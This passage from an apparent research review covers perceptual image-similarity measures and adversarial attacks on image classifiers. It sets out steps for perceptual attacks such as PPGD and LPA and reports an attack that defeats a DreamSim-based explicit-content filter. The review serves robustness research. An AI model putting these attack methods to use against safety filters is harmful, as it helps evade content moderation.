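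Fu and colleagues built their dataset, NIGHTS, from 100,000 sets of three pictures, which an image generator had made from prompts such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third. The researchers discarded a set as soon as anyone disagreed and kept the 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous votes. Adjusting a small part of DreamSim's three models to these votes raised its agreement with people's choices in the test portion from 90.8% to 96.2%.

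The 96.2% is not comparable with the 69.8% that LPIPS reached on BAPPS, because BAPPS kept its disputed cases. Removing every disputed case raises the best possible score to 100% and restricts the result to comparisons that people find easy.

DreamSim responds more to the foreground than to the background. Flipping the original left to right affected its choices less than removing colour or shading did. These properties are useful for finding similar pictures in a large collection, but they are a drawback for judging an attack, since people would notice a conspicuous pattern even in the background.

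### A measure that takes instructions

Similarity depends on what the viewer is asked to compare. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. TPIPS, the measure in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), lets the user specify in words which aspect to compare, such as "lighting" or "cat pose". It is a vision-language model trained on about a million human judgements.

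Annotators saw three generated pictures and, for each aspect, picked the one that differed most. TPIPS scores only pairs, so training has to turn pair scores into a choice among three. If $s_{12}$ is the similarity of pictures 1 and 2, and $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$ are those of the other two pairs, the predicted probability that people pick picture 3 is

$$P(3) = \frac{e^{s_{12}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

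where $\tau$ controls how decisive the prediction is. If pictures 1 and 2 are very similar, picture 3 is probably the odd one out.

Two people agreed on these questions 67.5% of the time, and guessing scores 33.3%. LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, but neither can take the aspect into account. When asked to rate each pair from 0 to 10, GPT-5.4 reached 55.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4%. The best version of TPIPS reached 64.7%, though newer general models may have narrowed the gap between general models and TPIPS.

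When the question is overall similarity, the newest measure has no general advantage. Wang and colleagues ran three measures on three datasets, with these agreement rates in per cent:

| Measure | BAPPS | NIGHTS | TPIPS data, overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (2018) | 68.4 | 76.4 | 53.9 |
| DreamSim (2023) | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 |
| TPIPS (2026) | 67.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 |

Each measure does best on the dataset that came with it, though two of the leads are small. BAPPS is the dataset closest to adversarial perturbations, because its distortions are mostly low-level, such as noise and blur. On BAPPS, neither newer measure improves on LPIPS, and TPIPS takes much more computation.

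### Choosing the closer picture and noticing a change

A high agreement rate shows that a measure usually ranks two altered versions of a picture as people do. It doesn't give the distance below which nobody sees a difference, which an attacker who wants an invisible change needs to know.

Agreement rates can't supply that limit. Suppose a measure assigns distances of 0.1 and 0.2 to two versions of a beach photograph, and the same distances to two versions of a gravel photograph. Multiplying both gravel distances by ten leaves the agreement rate unchanged, because every comparison is between two versions of the same original. But a budget of 0.2 now permits much less change to the gravel photograph. A measure could therefore match every human choice and still have no single budget that suits all pictures.

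The datasets also contain few changes near the limit of what people can perceive. Wang and colleagues avoided differences too subtle for people to judge reliably, and dropped an aspect from the test set when three of five annotators answered "can't tell". The two variants in a NIGHTS set are separate generated images rather than faintly altered copies.

Two of the projects tested whether people could see a difference. Zhang and colleagues showed people an original and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked if they were the same. This test compares pairs from different originals, so it checks whether distances mean the same thing across pictures. Measures that predicted choices well also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93, which is good evidence that the two abilities go together over a wide range of distortions. The test doesn't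 establish a safe value of LPIPS, because it scored how well each measure ordered the pairs, not the distance at which differences became visible.

The answers also contained errors. Of the control pairs, 80% were identical and the rest had heavy noise, but people called only 70.4% of all control pairs the same. They must therefore have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different, so a change that 12% of viewers report may still be invisible.

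Fu and colleagues used a harder procedure, flashing two pairs of pictures in alternation for half a second each. People called 20.4% of the altered pairs identical, although many of those differences would probably be obvious side by side. Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment could return to the original as often as they liked. A visibility limit therefore depends on the procedure and viewing distance as well as the measure. Researchers have paid less attention to same-or-different answers than to choices. *LipSim* (2023), for example, evaluated its own measure on NIGHTS with choices alone, because the same-or-different answers were not yet public.

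Ordinary noise and blur also differ from changes that an attacker computes. Ghildyal and Liu found that imperceptible adversarial changes could reverse the similarity rankings from every measure they tested. To use a perceptual distance as the limit on an attacker's changes, researchers would need people to judge whether many kinds of picture look the same or different after faint changes, including changes computed to fool the measure.

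## Perceptual distances in attacks and in training

Researchers fitted LPIPS and similar measures to people's judgements of ordinary distortions, but an attacker can use any of them as a budget. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, allow any change to a picture that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original within a limit $\varepsilon$. They call this the neural perceptual threat model. The attacker's problem is

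$$\max_{\tilde x} \; L(f(\tilde x), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, \tilde x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and $\phi(x)$ lists all the network features that LPIPS compares. Laidlaw and colleagues give every feature the same weight and take the square root of the usual sum, so their limits are on a different scale from ordinary LPIPS values. The features can come from the model under attack or from a separate network.

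To check that the limit reflects visibility, they collected about 14,000 same-or-different answers on 2,800 pairs of pictures, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of answers that reported a difference. This correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that one limit suits every picture.

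### Perceptual projected gradient descent

With an L∞ budget, the sign of the gradient gives the best small step, and clipping returns the picture to the permitted set. Neither shortcut works with LPIPS. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) replaces both with approximations, starting from the original picture plus a little noise:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the current picture.
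2. Treat the features as linear near this picture, so that a step $\delta$ changes them by $J\delta$. The matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each feature responds to each colour value.
3. Take the step that raises the loss most while changing the features by no more than $\eta$:

$$\delta = \eta\, \frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1} g}{\lVert J (J^{\top}J)^{-1} g \rVert_2}$$

4. If the distance from the original now exceeds $\varepsilon$, reduce it with Newton's method, which usually takes two or three rounds.
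5. Repeat from the new picture.

The matrix is far too large to invert, so the program solves the equations approximately with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the loss rises equally fast with either, but the features respond four times as strongly to the first. An ordinary gradient step changes both pixels equally. PPGD changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first, which raises the loss a little over twice as much as the ordinary step does for the same LPIPS distance. The attack therefore favours changes that have little effect on the LPIPS distance, whether or not people notice them.

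### The Lagrangian attack

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \; L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start with the original picture, a little noise and $\lambda = 0.01$.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression and scale it to length 1.
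3. Move a tiny distance in that direction to measure how fast LPIPS changes, then choose a step of the desired LPIPS size. The steps shrink from $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of $\varepsilon$ over the run.
4. If the picture ends up outside the limit, multiply $\lambda$ by ten. Run the search five times in all.
5. If the final picture is still outside, project it back as PPGD does.

LPA was the strongest attack in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, but it is not the strongest possible. Rony and colleagues instead looked for the smallest distance at which a model makes a mistake. Their program adjusts the penalty weight at every step, raising it while the model still gives the right answer. On three ImageNet classifiers, it needed a median LPIPS distance of 0.011, compared with 0.058 for LPA with a search over distance limits. Testing a model with LPA may therefore overstate its robustness.

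### Limiting the colour difference instead

A colour-distance attack needs no second network, because it limits the perturbation with a fixed formula. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Zhao and colleagues replaced the L2 norm in an attack by Carlini and Wagner with the colour-distance formula CIEDE2000. They found that perturbations with larger Lp norms could stay imperceptible and transferred better to other models.

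The limit steers the attack towards colour changes that people notice less. In plain LAB, for example, adding 8 levels to the green channel of a mid-grey pixel produces nearly twice the colour distance of adding 8 to the red, while the two changes are equal under an Lp norm. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses LAB for its attack because CIEDE2000's extra corrections make the optimisation harder and slower.

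*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compares PerC-AL, a second CIEDE2000 attack by Zhao's group, with the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack on ImageNet. Both succeeded about 99% of the time, but the total colour difference was 90.6 for PerC-AL and 152.5 for Carlini and Wagner. PerC-AL could have done better still, because Rony and colleagues found errors in its code that gave wrong colour differences and gradients. With a corrected formula, their own attack reached a median colour difference less than a fifth as large as PerC-AL's.

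A colour limit still can't distinguish a slight brightening from a checkerboard. LPIPS can, but only as well as its network's features allow.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for attacks within one norm. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) looks for the worst picture within an LPIPS limit instead:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x,\tilde x) \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{ce}}(f_\theta(\tilde x), y) \Big]$$

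The expectation is over the training pictures, and $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual training loss. At each training step, a faster version of LPA searches for the worst picture. It raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 during a single run and skips the final projection, so some training pictures fall outside the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them with five attacks that PAT had not used, at strengths that people found about equally visible. The JPEG attack perturbs the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, warping moves pixels slightly, and recolouring changes the picture's colours. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "All five" is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every one of the five attacks.

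| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

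Without adversarial training, the same kind of network labelled 89.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 2.4% under recolouring and almost none under the other attacks. PAT with AlexNet's features had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures as L2 training, but resisted all five attacks twice as often, mainly because it was better against warping and recolouring. L∞ training was still better against L∞ attacks.

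Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring the same attacked pictures with Lp norms and with LPIPS. The Lp sizes varied widely between kinds of attack, while the LPIPS distances were similar. An Lp budget that covered all the attacks would therefore have to be very large, which would make training much less effective.

PAT reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures more on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. With AlexNet's features, that accuracy fell from 86.8% to 71.6%, though the model withstood all the unseen attacks on 27.8% of pictures, compared with 1.0% for L∞ training. With the model's own features, PAT scored 21.9% under attack and 82.4% without one, about the same as a model trained directly on those attacks, which took roughly four times as long to train.

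The models are still not robust within the LPIPS limit itself. On ImageNet-100, LPA reduced the better PAT model's accuracy to 2.4%.

More recent defences have higher reported accuracy against unseen attacks, but not always against such varied ones. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a purification method, which tries to remove a perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. One version, adapted using only L∞ attacks, reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks with a budget of 12, and 73.6% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1. At the same nominal L2 budget, the PAT models had scored 33% to 35% and an L2-trained model 48%. The tests used different attack procedures, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Both unseen attacks also use Lp norms, so the results don't measure how well the method works against warping or recolouring.

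### Fooling the distance

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so replacing an Lp limit with an LPIPS limit makes the test of one network depend on another that has similar weaknesses. LPIPS can be large when people see no change, so the limit can exclude attacks that nobody would notice. It can also be small when people see an obvious change, and an attacker who searches within the limit is likely to find such cases.

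Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily small changes reverse a measure's rankings. They took 12,227 BAPPS comparisons in which everyone had chosen the same picture as closer to the original, then perturbed that picture until the measure ranked it as farther away. PGD changed each value by at most about 4 of 255 levels. A second attack changed a single pixel in a 64 by 64 picture and needed only the measure's output. The last two columns cover the comparisons that each measure had ranked correctly. All figures are percentages.

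| Measure | Ranked correctly before attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| WaDIQaM-FR (learned) | 83.3 | 100 | 31 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

LPIPS agreed with people much more often than L2 before the attack, but PGD reversed LPIPS's rankings about three times as often as L2's. L2 is a useful baseline because it has no learned features to exploit, so its reversals show that some pairs were nearly tied and easy to swap. DISTS did slightly better than L2 under PGD, so a measure built on network features isn't necessarily fragile under every attack.

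An attacker can fool a measure without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu warped pictures to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, kept the 2,726 in which they could see no change, and then applied 20 steps of PGD to them. These pictures reversed 10% to 43% of the rankings that each of 18 other measures had got right. WaDIQaM-FR was among the most resistant, at 11%, but PGD with full access to it had reversed practically all its rankings, so resistance to attacks transferred from another measure is weak evidence of robustness.

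Larger pictures were harder to attack. On another dataset, PGD reversed 84.7% of LPIPS's correct rankings at 64 by 64 pixels and 73.3% at 256 by 256. For DISTS, the rate fell from 12.0% to 3.7%. The researchers judged the changes to be invisible from their own inspection and the small average pixel differences, not from a test with viewers.

DreamSim has the same weakness. *LipSim* reports that, in a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a distance otherwise typical of pictures that show different things. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, changes each value by about two thirds of one level.

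An attacker can fool a filter that compares uploads with known pictures by making two very different pictures register as similar. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that labels a picture as explicit or safe according to its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the distance measure, the filter recognised 95.6% of explicit pictures without an attack and 5.4% under an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the distance measure but not the collection.

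### Training the distance under attack

One response is to train the distance itself adversarially. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues kept AlexNet's features unchanged and refitted only the weights that LPIPS gives them and the small network that predicts people's choices. During fitting, they perturbed one of the two distorted pictures to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

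R-LPIPS agrees with people almost as well as LPIPS does, scoring 69.2% against 69.8% when averaged over the six BAPPS test sets. Under a PGD attack on one distorted picture with a budget of 8/255, R-LPIPS scores 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. This gain is also small, perhaps because the underlying features are still as fragile as in LPIPS.

Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked the PAT models for CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited by R-LPIPS distance, keeping the nominal limit of 0.5. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

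| Model | PPGD, LPIPS limit | PPGD, R-LPIPS limit | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, own features | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

They conclude that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new distance, R-LPIPS. But a limit on R-LPIPS is not equivalent to one on LPIPS. In their tests, R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS to the same perturbed pictures, so an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5 may permit larger changes. They describe the changes as invisible and show examples, but ran no study with viewers. The results could therefore reflect a looser limit as well as a real weakness in PAT.

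Croce and colleagues retrained the features by continuing to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on ImageNet pictures perturbed within an L∞ budget of 4/255. They also fitted some versions to NIGHTS, the human judgements used to train DreamSim. The table shows the percentage of NIGHTS comparisons in which each distance chose the same picture as people did, before and after an attack on the reference picture. Guessing would score 50%, but a successful attack can lower the score to zero.

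| Distance | No attack | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, larger training margin | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%. Croce and colleagues suspect that it suppresses features that mean little to people and emphasises ones such as shape. It also protected CLIP against L2 attacks, even though the training had not included them.

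The improvement is much smaller for the low-level distortions in BAPPS, which are closer to adversarial perturbations. On these, the fitted version agreed with people 74.7% of the time without an attack but only 29.2% under the L∞ attack. The retrained models also classify unaltered pictures less accurately. Another version, trained to keep CLIP's original features and used in the filter for explicit pictures, recognised 92.2% of them without an attack and 75.0% with one.

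These tests use Lp norms to limit the attacks on a perceptual distance, although the distance was supposed to replace those norms. They show that faint pixel changes no longer change the distance much, but they do not show that every two pictures with a small distance between them look alike.

### A proven bound on sensitivity

The group behind R-LPIPS also built LipSim, which limits how fast the distance can change. Every layer of its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output can never change by more than its input does, measured in L2. The final features $f(x)$ have length 1, and LipSim compares them with the same cosine distance as DreamSim. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to one picture, then

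$$|d(x+\delta, z) - d(x, z)| = |\langle f(x+\delta) - f(x),\, f(z) \rangle| \le \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The first inequality holds because $f(z)$ has length 1, and the second because the network is 1-Lipschitz. So no attack can change the distance by more than the L2 size of the perturbation.

The same reasoning protects a choice between two pictures $x_0$ and $x_1$. The choice cannot change if the perturbation of the reference picture $x$ is smaller than

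$$R = \frac{|d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)|}{\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1) \rVert_2}$$

For example, if the two candidates' distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and their features are 0.5 apart, no perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.2 can change the choice.

Few networks are 1-Lipschitz, so the group trained one to imitate DreamSim's features and then fitted it to NIGHTS. During fitting, they could require a wider margin between the two distances. The table shows how this margin affects percentage agreement with people. The certified columns count only choices that match people's and provably stay the same under any perturbation of the stated L2 size.

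| Training margin | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

With the guarantee, LipSim scores 11 to 13 points lower than DreamSim's 96.2%. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. Even the largest size in the table averages less than a third of one level per value when spread over a 224 by 224 picture. LipSim resists larger attacks in practice, but without a proof.

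### Certifying a classifier within a perceptual limit

LipSim's proof covers the distance $d$, not a classifier attacked within a bound on $d$. Certifying the classifier would require proving that it correctly labels every picture $\tilde x$ with $d(x, \tilde x) \le \varepsilon$.

With an L2 limit, the permitted pictures form a ball around each original. If the gap between the classifier's two highest scores is $M$, and one unit of L2 change can reduce it by at most $K$, no change smaller than $M/K$ can alter the label. A perceptual limit defines a set with an irregular shape that varies from picture to picture. The set may include pictures with pixel values very different from the original's, because a good perceptual distance should permit large changes that people don't notice.

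The certificate needs a small distance to guarantee a small change in the classifier's scores. LipSim's bound does not help, because it guarantees only that a small pixel change produces a small distance. A network that gives every picture the same features would satisfy LipSim's bound, but every picture would then be within the limit.

One method for certifying perceptual distances uses randomised smoothing, which bases its answer on many noisy copies of a picture. *LipSim* explains that this method relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. DreamSim's cosine distance breaks this rule. If three feature lists point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the last add up to only 0.59. Using an approximate version of the rule makes the guarantee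 very loose, and generating the noisy copies takes a lot of computation.

A designer could avoid the geometry by giving the classifier only the features that define the distance. If the gap between its scores is $M$ and shrinks by at most $K$ per unit of feature change, the label cannot change at any perceptual distance below $M/K$. But the classifier would have to give the same label to any two pictures with nearly identical features, even if people saw a cat in one and a dog in the other. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the same failure with handwritten digits and Lp limits.

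## What people see in adversarial images

An adversarial example is usually described as a picture altered so that a model's answer changes but people's answers stay the same. Benchmarks keep the original picture's label as the correct answer, usually without checking whether people would still give it. Since 2018, several groups have tested this by showing people the altered pictures.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

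Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer from neural networks to people. They computed perturbations on ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black and white patterns that cut processing short, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up in the error rate.

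The perturbations had an L∞ budget of 32 levels, so they were plainly visible, and any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. More than half of the participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, so it probably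 uses the same data and doesn't count as a replication.

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with a budget of 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the targeted label more often than chance. A general loss of picture quality can't explain this, because it would favour neither label.

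Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the perturbations fool people only when time is short. The evidence for that limit is weak, consisting of their own inspection and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They suggest that a perturbation this strong may simply cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

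### Unlimited time and fainter changes

Their main experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, the range common in attacks on networks. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a cat, say. About 390 people took part in each of three versions:

- Both copies showed a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident of "cat" and the other made them less confident.
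- The photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants answered both "which is more like a cat?" and "which is more like a truck?" about such pairs.

Sharper edges could explain a preference in the cat photographs, and visible distortion could explain a preference in the mirrored pairs. Neither explains why the choice between the cat and truck versions changed when the question changed.

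People chose the copy that the networks favoured 3 to 5 points more often than chance for the cat photographs, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two versions. At a budget of 2 levels, the rate in the last version was 52%, while a network that had played no part in computing the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. If a perturbation sways a share $s$ of choices and the rest are coin tosses, the rate is

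$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

so 52% corresponds to swaying 4% of people's choices, and 85.3% to swaying about 71% of the network's. The human effect is reliable across hundreds of people but very small. It also isn't a misreading. When participants had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

The type of model used to make the perturbation also affected people's choices. When people compared a perturbation from a vision transformer with one from a convolutional network, they picked the transformer's as more like the target at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The transformer's perturbations contained more edge-like structure, and people tended to pick the copy with more of it.

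### Perturbations from robust networks

The effect is much larger when the perturbation comes from a network that has had adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations on several versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in this training. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a masking pattern afterwards, and asked 119 people to choose among nine kinds of animal.

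At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations generated with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained to resist L2 changes of 3, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same budget, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

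The perturbations could have an L2 norm of up to 30. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per value, ten times what the network was trained to resist. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the altered picture is still far closer to its original than to most other photographs. By the strict definition, many of these pictures are no longer adversarial examples, because people also see different content in them.

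### Why the changes become readable

An ordinary network can use any pattern that helps it predict a label, even one that means nothing to people. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a proposal by Ilyas and others that adversarial examples exist because networks exploit features that are predictive but not causal, to which people may be far less sensitive. Adversarial training discourages networks from using such features if small changes can reverse them.

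Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, and a positive total means "dog" while a negative total means "cat". For a typical dog, the shape of the muzzle contributes 1 and each of 100 faint texture cues contributes 0.05, for a total of 6. An attacker who can lower every cue's contribution by 0.1 turns each texture cue into −0.05. The total falls to 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and the answer becomes "cat". A classifier that uses only the muzzle falls from 1 to 0.9 and is still right, so adversarial training favours it. To change its answer, an attacker has to alter the muzzle, which a person can see.

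On this account, the gradient of a robust network points towards changes in features that people also use. That fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, and the finding by Croce's group that adversarial training brought CLIP's judgements of similarity closer to people's. But a network can share some features with people and still process images very differently. According to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people could recognise the pictures that most strongly activated a robust ResNet-50's outputs. The changes that the network was insensitive to were still specific to it, and often made pictures harder for people and other networks to recognise.

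*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers tested each matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's answers, while the majority vote of other participants matched at least 85%. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because each answer matched exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers, so the informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others.

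Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. The researchers deliberately chose contentious pictures, so agreement on ordinary photographs is presumably higher.

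### Seeing or guessing

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. They took this as a sign that people and machines give weight to some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disagree. They found the agreement weak and highly variable, and attribute what agreement there was to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. People who are made to choose from a list will give an answer even if they see nothing in the image that resembles it. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

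This objection applies to some of the later experiments more than others. Someone who has to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may well search for any hint of fur or ears without ever seeing a cat. But guesses can beat chance only if people can pick up something in the perturbation, so the result shows that they are sensitive to it, though not that the picture's apparent content changed. Guessing is a poor explanation for the results with pictures from robust networks, because the original animal was always among the nine answers and people mostly stopped choosing it.

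### A ceiling on robust accuracy

If an attack changes what people see, a benchmark that keeps the original label counts a sensible answer as a mistake. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how often this happens on CIFAR-10 with the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. Their best model labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled it, and on average got about 1,675 right. If people would read the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set is

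$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%$$

Some of the human errors were guesses, so the team also counted invalid pictures, those that no longer fit their original label. They added GPT-4 as a fourth rater and treated a picture as valid if two of the four named the original object, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* includes an example at the same budget in which most observers took an altered house for a road.

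Because 727 of the 10,000 pictures are invalid, a model that classifies pictures as people do can't score much above 92.7%. A model could score higher only by lucky guesses or by keeping the old label after the content has changed, which is the fault that invariance attacks exploit.

Both figures are rough. Only three raters, all from one research team, judged the pictures, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures is optimistic. If people misread 2% of those, the 90.5% figure falls to 89%. The raters also misread more than a tenth of the original versions of the same pictures, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. AutoAttack computed the pictures on one robust model, and another model would produce different pictures and perhaps a different ceiling.

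Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at a similar limit with a different method. They measured how accuracy under attack grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data, and their fitted curves level off near 90% however much computing power is available. The match with the human figure is suggestive, but the curves extend far beyond the data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training their best model took somewhat over 10²¹.

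The ceiling explains only part of the current shortfall. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such tests, ranks the 2024 model first on CIFAR-10 at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *VanillaBench* instead lists a model by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) as the most robust, at 75.28%. They took the trained 2024 model and added a step that suppresses small variations in its features. The higher score holds only under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 73.10% for the model under an attack that accounts for the added step when computing gradients.

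The best model therefore gets about 26% of attacked pictures wrong, and invalid pictures account for about 7 of those 26 percentage points. Excluding them would raise its accuracy to 79.5%. Most of its errors are still on pictures that people can read.

### What a human limit has to specify

People respond very differently to the same perturbation limit depending on what they are asked. At 16 levels, people in the tests by Veerabadran and colleagues leaned towards the copy that networks favoured, but made relatively few errors when they had to name what a single picture showed. At 32 levels, where the perturbation is plainly visible, people with unlimited time still chose correctly between cat and dog for 86.5% of the pictures. Researchers who propose a distance to match human judgement therefore have to state whether it predicts when people notice a change, lean towards another label, or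 give that label outright.

The limit also needs a viewing time, because a moderator who glances at thousands of uploads will miss different things from an examiner who studies one photograph. It needs a defined group of observers and a threshold for how many of them may react, because two people looking at the same contentious picture often disagree. With hundreds of participants, a 52% preference is statistically clear, but it would hardly matter to a single viewer.

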